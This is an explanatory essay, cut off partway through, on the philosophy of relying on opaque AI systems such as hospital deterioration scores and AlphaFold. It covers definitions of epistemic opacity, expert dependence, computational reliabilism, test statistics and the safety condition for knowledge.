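# Accepting answers from AI systems that people cannot understand

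## Opaque AI systems and the kinds of knowledge at stake

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow the steps by which it reached its output. Doctors, courts, banks and scientists now take answers from opaque systems, and often the people who built a system cannot follow its steps either. Philosophers of science came to the subject from debates about computer simulations too large for anyone to check, and theorists of knowledge came to it from the much older question of what a layperson gets from an expert. Both groups want to know what a person has and lacks when she accepts a correct answer but cannot see why it is correct.

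Suppose a doctor on a night shift uses software that reads her patient's record and displays a number, 68 out of 100, for the risk that the patient will get much worse before morning. It gives no reasons. Hospitals already run software roughly like this. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *AI tool can predict hospitalized patients at risk of deterioration*, the Epic Deterioration Index turns 31 clinical measures into an early-warning score that predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, go into cardiopulmonary arrest, or die in hospital. Duke Health began using its own deterioration model in May 2025, and in April 2026 the Duke Institute of Health Innovation (DIHI) reported that the model was spreading across the health system. Real products may show their users more than a number, but the doctor in this example sees only the number, to isolate the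 problem.

If a clinician moves a patient to intensive care because she expects the software's score to be right, she relies on the score. If she had judged the patient stable but accepts the score over her own judgment, she also defers to it. Trust is narrower than reliance, because it means relying on someone who must answer for letting you down. She can trust a colleague in that sense, and perhaps the hospital that bought the software. She probably cannot trust the software itself, because it cannot be held accountable.

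### Why reading the weights does not help

Suppose the score comes from a neural network, which consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. The simplest version is the perceptron, an early design that Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses as an example. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum is over a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron might have two inputs, one that equals 1 when the pulse is fast and one that equals 1 when the blood pressure is low. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, anyone can see from these numbers that the unit outputs 1 only when the patient shows both signs, because 1 + 1 exceeds 1.5 and a single 1 does not. With a threshold of 0.5, either sign would be enough.

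A modern network stacks such units in many layers, with thousands or millions of weights that no person chooses. Engineers start with more or less arbitrary weights, run the records of past patients through the network, and compare each output with what happened to the patient. They then have a program adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times. As Creel points out, a machine learning system therefore involves at least two algorithms. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and know it well, but nobody wrote the second algorithm, which is the rule the trained network uses to turn a record into a score. That rule exists only as the weights that training produced.

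A persistent engineer with the weights and the patient's record could recompute the score of 68 unit by unit. This would confirm the arithmetic, but she still would not know which facts about the patient mattered, how much any one unit contributed, or, without redoing the whole calculation, what a slightly different record would have scored. So a system can be opaque even to someone with complete access to it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, criticises the common habit of assuming that being able to see a system means knowing how it works.

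### What "opaque" means

Most later writers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which distinguishes a weaker condition from a stronger one. Let P be a process, X an agent and t a time.

- P is epistemically opaque to X at t if and only if P has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
- P is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's own nature rules out knowing all of those elements.

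"Epistemically relevant" means, roughly, bearing on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys leaves the details to the case, since one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. According to Müller (2025) in *Deep opacity in AI*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later tightened the definition so that the relevant elements are the steps of the justification, and a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey those steps.

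On either version, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so it makes little sense to ask whether software is opaque without asking to whom. The weaker condition is met whenever a person doesn't know even one relevant element of a process, so nearly every process is opaque to nearly everyone. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems a more useful way to describe it. The doctor's position improves if she learns that the score depends heavily on breathing rate, even though she is still far from knowing everything relevant.

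Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads the phrase about X's nature as a claim about the cognitive limits people actually have in their circumstances. On this reading, a process is essentially opaque to people as long as they have no realistic way to overcome those limits. A new research tool could therefore make an essentially opaque process less so, and whether any tool has done this is an empirical question.

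Humphreys traced the opacity of simulations to computations so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them. Creel thinks speed is irrelevant, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can examine the code and logs afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, since checking every step of a large program could take longer than a lifetime. Interaction is another, since someone who has checked every step may still not see how the steps together produce the result. Neural networks add a difficulty that many simulations lack. A physicist who simulates a fluid usually starts from equations she knows, even if she cannot trace them through the computation, whereas the doctor's score was never based on such equations.

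Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning, which Creel, Greif and Müller all cite, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where the vendor knows how the score works but will not tell. The second is lack of expertise, where the vendor publishes the code but the doctor cannot read it. The third is the method itself, which fits huge numbers of weights to data by mathematical optimisation and need not produce anything on the scale of human reasoning. A law can end secrecy and a consultant can supply expertise, but neither removes the opacity that comes from the method.

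Müller similarly distinguishes types of opacity by who lacks an explanation. Opacity is shallow when a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided" but could find out why. It is standard black-box opacity when the bank's analysts cannot tell either, and deep when no analyst could find out, however carefully people built the system. Much public complaint about black boxes concerns shallow opacity, which raises serious questions about power but few about knowledge, because somebody has the reasons or could get them.

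Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what one would know about the system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data. Each catches errors that the others miss. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared two packages that were meant to implement the same model. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the code will not reveal this. In the hospital, one would need run transparency to detect a blood result filed under the wrong patient.

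A system can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. Neural networks are a striking example because their structure can be fairly plain, at least in a small network, while the learned algorithm stays hidden. Humphreys had concluded in an earlier book that where opacity cannot be eliminated, scientists should stop insisting on transparency, treat the link between model and result as a black box, and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that partial transparency is often available when full transparency is not, and that scientists need it to detect errors and to explain anything.

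### The model, the grounds and the patient

When the doctor complains that she does not understand the score, she could mean several things. She may not understand how the model gets from records to scores in general. She may not understand the grounds for this output, that is, why her patient scored 68 when the man in the next bed, who looks worse, scored 30. Or she may not understand the subject, which is the patient and what is going wrong in the patient's body.

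Müller observes that people who ask "why?" of a decision want a justification in terms of reasons, and that a causal story alone will not satisfy them. A full list of multiplications would explain what caused the score of 68, but the doctor wants reasons that count in favour of it. Knowing the grounds for one score would not give her an understanding of the whole model. Creel warns that a person may be able to trace a few simple paths through a system yet be unable to understand its general behaviour.

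Greif reports that Florian Boge calls a model h-opaque when an observer has no insight into how it operates, and w-opaque when the observer has no insight into what it represents. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, a network whose workings no one can follow might direct a radiologist to a shadow on a scan that she can then see and interpret herself.

The reverse also happens. CONCERN, a system described in Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, predicts deterioration from patterns in what nurses write down. Suppose it showed the doctor that her patient's score had risen because the nurses were making more entries than usual. She would have the grounds, or a good part of them, and could reasonably infer that the nurses were worried, but she would know no more than before about whether the patient was bleeding or infected. A system can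 evidently be very useful to patients without identifying what is wrong with them. Columbia University reports that in a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, CONCERN detected deterioration almost two days earlier than the usual methods and cut the risk of death by more than 35%.

### Believing, knowing and understanding

Suppose the patient does get worse that night. A doctor who expected this only because of a gloomy feeling held a true belief. A doctor who accepted the score because the hospital had tested the software on thousands of earlier patients held, on most accounts, a justified belief, and it would have been justified even if the patient had not got worse. Knowledge requires more than truth or justification alone. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the standard analysis, on which a person knows that p when she believes p, has good reasons to believe p,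 and p is true.

Those conditions are not quite enough for knowledge. If the software read another patient's chart by mistake, and both patients happened to be in danger, the doctor would have a true belief and good reasons for it. But she would be right by luck, and few people would say that she knew her patient was in danger. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a reason good enough. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot defend it.

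Understanding differs from knowing that something is so. It means grasping why, well enough to explain it and apply the explanation to new cases. A doctor who understands that her patient is bleeding internally can say which drugs would make matters worse and what to look for in the next patient with the same complaint. The doctor with the 68 can do neither, though she may still know that her patient is in danger. Hardwig gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist with unsurpassed credentials tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the credentials but has no notion of what a quark is. Hardwig finds it paradoxical to say that he knows quarks are fundamental particles, but argues that this conclusion is hard to avoid.

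### Depending on experts

Hardwig's paper is the classic argument that it would be a disaster for people like the doctor to believe only what they can check. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence for either belief, but he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it. He argues that this can make a belief rational even when the believer has not done the inquiry and could not do it, and cannot judge the expert's evidence or perhaps even follow it. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and if he tried to check his experts, he would mostly have to rely on other experts.

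Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. The team then split into five geographic groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community as a whole has the knowledge and no single member does.

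The weak point is his claim that an expert's word gives a layperson no evidence that it is true. If that were so, most of the 99 authors would lack evidence for their own paper, and it would be hard to say who had any. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but keeps the point about dependence, which seems like the right correction. The doctor can then treat a cardiologist's opinion as evidence about her patient, and the argument for relying on the cardiologist still holds.

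Hardwig's argument carries over to the risk score only if the chain of appeals ends with someone who possesses the evidence, a condition he mentions almost in passing. The physics case meets this condition. No single author held the whole justification, but each piece of it was somebody's work, and the team met to argue over the analysis. For the score of 68, the chain runs from the doctor to the hospital's committee, then to the vendor and its engineers, who do not have the reasons that lead from this patient's record to this number. Pooling what they all know would not produce those reasons. Humphreys had similarly said that the opacity of simulations has very different sources from the division of labour among scientists.

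The engineers do have test results, which are evidence that the software is usually right and so, indirectly, that it is right about this patient. The doctor has still lost some things she had with the cardiologist, even if the chain can properly end with those results. She could object, for example, that the patient takes a drug that slows the pulse, and he could tell her whether it mattered. Hardwig allows laypeople few defences against experts beyond this sort of questioning and suspicion of their motives. The doctor cannot question a bare number, and the only motives she can suspect are those of the company that sells the software.

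People disagree about how much this matters. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output. In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran remarked that much of this opacity is the same in kind as that of human experts, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, thought the comparison failed in one respect, because a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but nobody can do this with a language model.

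Schliesser drew a comparison with air crashes, where engineers can often use recorders and wreckage to work back to the cause. The comparison also answers another reader's objection that refrigerators and MRI machines are opaque by this standard too, since an expert can usually find out why one failed even though most users cannot. Battistoli went further and said that, as far as anyone knows, nobody could ever audit a language model in this way. Schliesser would not rule out such an audit, and his caution seems right, since Battistoli's claim depends on ongoing research.

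The doctor still has to decide what to do with the 68, and the literature contains several proposals. One is to test the system, which supporters consider sufficient if it has a long enough record of being right about patients like hers. Critics demand more than tests because a good record may make a belief reasonable without making it knowledge. Where the subject permits, she might check the answer itself, as a computer can check every line of a mathematical proof no matter what produced it. Interpretability researchers propose to examine the inside of the model and describe how it arrived at its output in terms that people can use. The most ambitious proposal is to learn from the model, so that doctors come to understand for themselves whatever it has found about patients.

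## The case that a tested record is enough

Most people who rely on an instrument cannot say how it works, and few stop using it for that reason. A nurse trusts a digital thermometer because thermometers of that make have agreed with more accurate ones. Supporters of testing want the doctor to treat her score of 68 the same way, if the hospital knows how many of its past patients with scores in the sixties got worse.

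### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine is the best precedent for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Randomised trials can justify a treatment without explaining how it works. Chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so if that group does clearly better, the treatment is very probably the reason.

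In medicine, an explanation can make doctors more confident without making them right more often. Medical theories have often failed when tested. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because these people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and presumably somebody had a plausible account of why each of them would work.

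The same argument applies to AI. If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than one that doctors can follow, a hospital that insists on the one they can follow will miss patients it could have treated. Doctors' own judgment is not very transparent either. An experienced physician who lowers a dose for an old patient with bad kidneys can give reasons afterwards, but she may not know whether those reasons led to her decision, and probably nobody has measured her error rate. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) similarly argues that a medical algorithm's reliability gives doctors reason to accept its results even though they cannot follow its computation.

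Critics answer that more accurate software may not make patients healthier, since doctors might make better use of a slightly less accurate system if they could see what it had considered. That is possible, but a trial could settle it by comparing what happens to patients under each system. The precedent calls for this kind of test, because drug trials measure what happens to people. Most tests of a risk score instead compare its predictions with old records. The year-long trial of CONCERN was much closer to a drug trial because it counted deaths.

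A test on old records can mislead, as a pneumonia study showed. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care was keeping them alive. The ratings were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but it would have been dangerous to use them to decide who could go home. Some people conclude that doctors must be able to understand the model. Defenders of testing reply that nobody had tested the network for deciding whom to send home, and that regulators should approve each system for specific decisions, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. This reply is mostly right, but somebody still has to notice that the new decision differs from the one tested, and that is easier with a model people can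 understand.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have turned the case for testing into a general theory. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, started from computer simulations. If a scientist had to survey every step of a computation before she could believe the result, she could believe almost nothing in computational science. They drop that requirement and adapt the reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Their definition, which they call computational reliabilism, comes to this:

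- If S believes p at time t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

One success does not make a process reliable. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but tomorrow's cup may well be awful. With a good machine, tomorrow's cup is likely to be good too, and a customer benefits from this without knowing how the machine works.

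Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did. In their view, a scientist may accept a result without defending each step of the computation, but if she claims that a checking procedure is reliable, she must give reasons. The methods behind those reasons must be reliable too, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In the hospital case, their view seems to let the doctor accept the 68 but to require the committee that bought the software to have evidence that it works.

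Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence. The first is verification and validation, in which programmers check that the code correctly computes its mathematical model and scientists compare the output with measurements. The second is whether quite different models give results that agree. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked populations travelling between regions. If both predict the same course, the prediction probably doesn't come from a quirk of either model. The third is the history of methods that worked or failed in earlier software, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

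Verification helps less with the doctor's software, which has no known equations behind it for the code to match, so most of the weight falls on validation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- Technical performance includes error rates, the handling of data, and how well the system copes when the data change.
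- Scientific practice includes whether the concepts built into the system make sense given what the field already knows.
- Social scrutiny includes replication, testing and debate by people other than the developers.

No indicator is decisive, and one that looked convincing ten years ago may become less so as methods improve. Durán also says that a track record is only evidence of reliability, which is a propensity, meaning what the system would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has not encountered.

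Durán rejects the view that high accuracy alone is enough to justify accepting a system's answer. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. It scored 0.954 at separating the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, which suggested that the original result was more than an artefact of the training. Durán denies that this justifies calling a stranger a criminal because of his face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network draws on no knowledge of either.

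Testing alone could lead to the same verdict. Wu and Zhang showed that a network could tell two collections of photographs apart, but not that it could find criminals in a crowd. Most people in a crowd have committed no crime, so even a small rate of false alarms would make suspects of many innocent people.

A harder problem is that Durán, as he acknowledges, offers no way to weigh the indicators against each other. Suppose a hospital's software has excellent accuracy, a sensible choice of inputs and almost no monitoring. The theory gives the committee a good list of things to ask about, but no way to decide whether to switch the software on.

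### What test results establish

Rates that look excellent can also mislead people who read them correctly. Suppose a program looks for a disease that 2% of patients have. Its sensitivity is 95%, which means that it flags 95% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is also 95%, which means that it clears 95% of the patients who don't. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 are ill and the program flags 190 of them. The other 9,800 are well, but it flags 5% of them by mistake, which is 490 people. The share of positive results that are right is therefore

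190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 0.28

A doctor who believes every positive result will be wrong about almost three quarters of them, even though the program is right about 95% of patients overall. A negative result is right about 99.9% of the time, because only 10 of the 9,320 patients whom the program clears are ill. So a reliabilist has to say which process she means, since believing the program is much more reliable when it clears a patient than when it flags one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that cleared every patient would be right 98% of the time.

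The chance that a positive result is right also depends on where the program runs. Out of 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, the same program would flag 1,900 who are ill and 400 who are healthy, so about 83% of positive results would be right. The program is still useful in the first hospital, where a positive result raises the probability of disease from 2% to 28%. That is enough to justify another test but not to start treatment.

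The number of tests also matters. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing 300 tests without a failure is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. So if a system passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests passed without a failure, so a bound of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests.

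The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Three hundred readings from ten patients are not 300 independent tests, because a system that gets one reading from a patient right will probably get the next one right too. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over all patients. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare blood disorder and the system is wrong about every one of them. A random sample of 300 patients has about a 74% chance of including nobody with the disorder, so the system has a good chance of a perfect score. Its overall failure rate is below 1%, but that rate doesn't apply to patients with the disorder.

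### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the strongest example of an opaque system with a record worth relying on. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to work out what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Laboratories can determine shapes by experiment, but this is slow and expensive, and by 2020 the main public archive held only about 170,000. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, it had predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins by 2024, when its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. No general theory of folding exists to check these predictions against, and nobody has managed to extract one from the network.

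Confidence in AlphaFold comes largely from blind tests. Every two years the organisers of a competition called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences and must submit predictions before they see the answers, so they cannot tune their programs to fit them, even by accident. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold beat the other entries by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

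AlphaFold also estimates which parts of its predictions are reliable. Each amino acid in a prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the structure around it will match experiment. A biologist who sees high scores along the core of a protein and very low ones along a loose tail can use the core and ignore the tail, which may have no fixed shape. She can check the scores by comparing them with the prediction errors found when laboratories later determine the structures. The scores cover only local accuracy. AlphaFold may predict two halves of a protein well but put them at the wrong angle to each other, so it provides a separate estimate for that error.

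Biologists use most of these structures without testing them. In drug discovery, for example, chemists generate candidate molecules to fit a predicted structure and then test only the molecules they select. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether an untested structure of this kind is scientific knowledge, and sets out three claims that conflict:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
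2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows in a suitable way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning inaccessible to every human being.

Requiring a supporting theory has some intuitive appeal. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. Someone with one lottery ticket in a million knows the odds but doesn't know that her ticket will lose. A guru with a good record of predicting Nobel-winning discoveries would not deserve the prizes. The paper therefore keeps this requirement, along with the claim that AlphaFold produces knowledge, and gives up the claim that scientific knowledge must be accessible to somebody. It proposes that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of folding, and that science as an institution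 can know the principle although no scientist does. The proposal builds on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to a social system that filters out errors and puts its results to further use.

This is a lot to accept for the sake of a supporting theory. Nobody has shown that the network contains a principle of folding, and the paper acknowledges that the network may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature. A simpler view is that a prediction can also count as knowledge when a method that is good at filtering out errors produces it from enough data. The paper considers a similar amendment and objects that it would show only that the outputs are reliable, which was the starting assumption. A reliabilist would reply that reliability is enough for knowledge. The lottery example still counts somewhat against her, because predicted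 structures with the same confidence score have much the same evidence behind them, and a few are wrong. Philosophers who think a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false will want more than a good record.

The paper also argues that computational reliabilism fails for AlphaFold because nobody can validate a structure that no laboratory has determined, and no expert knows enough to judge it. But reliabilists never asked for a separate test of each result, and the blind tests validated the method on proteins whose shapes the predictors did not know. A better objection is that the 200 million predictions probably include many proteins unlike any in the tests, because some kinds of protein are much easier to study in a laboratory than others. Drug researchers can accept this risk because they test the molecules before any patient takes them, but the doctor on the night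 shift has no later stage to catch a mistake.

### Rare cases and changed conditions

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, leaned towards reliabilism but came to see a serious difficulty with it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) explains that he worried about errors too rare to affect a system's success rate but bad enough to destroy its claim to be a source of knowledge. Durán's example is a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. Humphreys thought that one such error could be grounds for no longer calling the program reliable. This is too strong as a rule about any single bad error, since few surgeons would count as reliable under it. It is more convincing when the error reveals a whole class of cases that the record never covered.

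The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a number linked to its horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4. Its record of working properly there was accurate, but that record didn't cover Ariane 5's different flight path, which pushed the number above the limit.

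Moving a system to another place can cause similar trouble. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its supporters reported success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors thought best. The American record therefore couldn't be assumed to hold abroad, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong. Using a system can also change the conditions it was tested under. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because the pneumonia network ranked them as safe, more of them would have died and the ranking would no longer have been accurate.

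Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane engineers had not properly checked the old software against the new rocket's flight, and he notes that formal verification, which checks a program mathematically against its specification, would have found the fault. So the engineers should have withheld their confidence before the launch. This is a fair verdict on Ariane, but formal verification involves examining the code, and a neural network has no line of code that someone could check for an error about asthmatics. Hindsight is also a danger, because after any disaster it is easy to name the missing indicator.

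Supporters of testing also have more practical replies. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call for stress tests under foreseeable changes, separate results for different groups of patients, monitoring after release, and proper notice to users when the software changes. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to someone, and it works well when failures are common and show up quickly. A hospital that scores 50 patients a night and learns by morning who got worse would soon notice a general decline in accuracy. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, the same hospital would see it about once every 200 nights and might well mistake it for bad luck.

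Calibrated confidence can help before the harm occurs. A system is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of getting worse, about 70% do. A hospital could also have the software abstain when a patient's record differs too much from those it learned from, or list conditions under which nobody should use it. These measures would be very useful to a doctor who otherwise sees only the number 68. Yet calibration is tested on past cases, so a change that makes the predictions less accurate can also make the confidence figures less accurate. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the performance of doctors and software requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor tonight cannot tell from past figures whether to follow the software or her own judgment.

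In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that experienced operators can respond to features of a situation that no one could write down as rules. In one of their examples, an opaque program flags a person as a threat, and a human who reviews the footage sees that he is unarmed. If the same program controlled an autonomous weapon, there might be nobody to stop it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) suggests that people in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers of such systems, like dog handlers. A handler doesn't know exactly what a dog has smelled, but she has worked with it for years and knows when to doubt it. She also remains responsible for the outcome, so others can trust her even if they can only rely on the dog.

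Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect. An especially serious difference is that dogs change slowly, while developers may retrain a model within weeks, and much of what a handler has learned about the old version may not apply to the new one. A handler's experience is also a kind of track record, with the same gaps where cases are rare. In the example of the unarmed man, the operator could see the answer for herself. The doctor can examine her patient, but the software is most valuable when it warns her before there is anything to see, and she then has little evidence to weigh against the number. Experiments on over-reliance give further reason to doubt that people will catch a system's errors just because they are in charge of it.

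The disagreement comes down to whether people can establish a model's reliability from the outside for the cases that matter most. They evidently can for common cases with quick, clear results, and AlphaFold shows that they don't need a theory of the subject to do it. It is much harder for a rare disorder or a new epidemic, where there may be no record until some patients have been harmed. Critics conclude that someone has to look inside the model, but they would still have to show through testing that this predicts its failures in such cases.

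## The case that a good record does not give the user knowledge

Suppose the hospital's software has an excellent record on thousands of patients like this one, still works as it did during the tests, and gives a correct warning. Several philosophers would still deny that the doctor who accepts the warning knows her patient is in danger. They need not advise her to ignore it, since people often have to act without knowing. But they think she lacks something she would have if she had worked out the answer herself or heard it from a good colleague.

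### Right by luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who accepts an opaque system's prediction of a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and his belief is true. They argue that he does not have knowledge, because he is lucky to be right.

The idea about luck is much older. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Bertrand Russell made it explicit in 1948. In Russell's example, a man looks at a stopped clock and happens to do so at a moment when it shows the right time. His belief is true and he has a perfectly normal reason for it, but five minutes later he would have been wrong. Many philosophers therefore add a safety condition to the definition of knowledge. One common version is:

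- S knows that p only if S could not easily have formed a false belief in the way S formed the belief that p.

To apply the condition, they consider situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. A belief based on the stopped clock is false in many of them, but one based on a working clock rarely is. The condition also explains why someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that her ticket will lose, since only a few balls would have to fall differently for her to be wrong.

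Schmidt and colleagues use their own version, which they call Safety*, and apply it relative to the doctor's perspective. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The doctor knows only if, relative to his perspective, his belief could not easily be false.
2. AI systems sometimes malfunction.
3. He cannot follow how the system reached its prediction, and he cannot check whether it is correct.
4. A mistake could be very serious for the patient.
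5. So, relative to his perspective, his belief could easily be false, in spite of his evidence that the system is reliable.
6. So he does not know.

A lot depends on the phrase about the doctor's perspective. On the usual version, safety depends on how things actually are. If the software is working properly tonight and would also have worked on any similar patient, the doctor's belief is safe, even if he can't show that it is. But if safety is judged relative to his perspective, a malfunction he can't rule out seems to count against him even if the system was nowhere near having one. This view has some merit, because a doctor who can't tell a broken system from a working one is in a worse position than a doctor who can. But reliabilists deny that a person has to be able to tell from her own perspective that her belief was reliably formed, so they have little reason to accept a condition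 that depends on that perspective.

The premise about stakes is also open to doubt, because the software is no less accurate when the disease is worse. Perhaps high stakes mean that the doctor needs more evidence before he acts, but do not change what he knows.

A good record is less able to make a user's belief safe when the system has learned a shortcut. A hospital might scan its suspected cancer patients on one machine and everyone else on another. A network trained on these scans might recognise faint marks that the first machine leaves on its images, and ignore the tumours. A doctor who believed the network would usually be right about that hospital's patients. But her belief about any one patient would have been false if a porter had taken him to the other machine, so it is unsafe even on the usual version of safety. More tests at the same hospital would not reveal the problem. A reliabilist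 such as Durán could answer that this network was never reliable, because his notion of reliability includes how a system would do in cases it has not encountered. Reliability in this sense is close to safety, and the two sides mostly disagree about what the doctor must be able to see for herself.

The argument may also imply that people know much less than they seem to. By the same reasoning, a nurse who reads a digital thermometer doesn't know a feverish child's temperature, because she cannot see how the thermometer works, thermometers sometimes break, and a wrong reading could harm the child. Schmidt and colleagues could reply that the nurse can check the reading by feeling the child's forehead or fetching another thermometer, and can dismiss a reading of 12 degrees as absurd. The doctor, by contrast, has to choose a treatment now and may not learn for years whether the cancer returns.

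This reply works for thermometers but less well for laboratory tests. An oncologist chooses drugs partly from a pathology report on the tumour, which she usually cannot check herself, and the stakes are just as high. The laboratory can repeat the test, but a hospital could also compare the recurrence prediction with that of a second model, built by other people from other data. The comparison would improve the doctor's position even though both models stayed opaque. So the lack of any independent way to catch an error seems to be a bigger problem than opacity, which matters mainly because it removes one such way.

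It also matters which belief the doctor forms. If the system puts the risk of recurrence at 10% and he concludes that the cancer won't return, he could easily be wrong, since about one such patient in ten relapses. He could be wrong just as easily if he understood every step of the calculation. An argument against opacity therefore has to be about his belief that the risk is 10% and not, say, 40%. Nobody can confirm that belief from a single patient, because she might relapse or stay well at either level of risk. This supports the argument made by Schmidt and colleagues, since it makes the prediction even harder to check than an ordinary diagnosis.

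Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. In a well-known example, the host of a party pays a woman to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. If Michael, a man the host wants to avoid, turns up, she will give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party. A guest who nearly came disguised as Michael asks her the way and gets the right answer. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have heard the same directions and been wrong. Defenders of safety reply that the danger had passed by the time he asked, since he wasn't wearing the disguise. If that is right, a belief based on a system that is working tonight isn't unsafe just because the system might have broken down last week, at least on the usual version of the safety condition.

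### Nobody to trust

An oncologist who can't check a pathology report can still trust the pathologist to have done the work properly. In the view of Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, science depends on relationships like this one, and opaque AI breaks them. Her starting point is what she calls the necessary trust view, which she finds widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists work together. Her argument goes as follows:

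1. Research teams produce results that no single member can vouch for, so scientists depend on work they cannot check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust the people who did the work, and if training, peer review and proper records give them good reason to.
3. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions is a proper object of trust.
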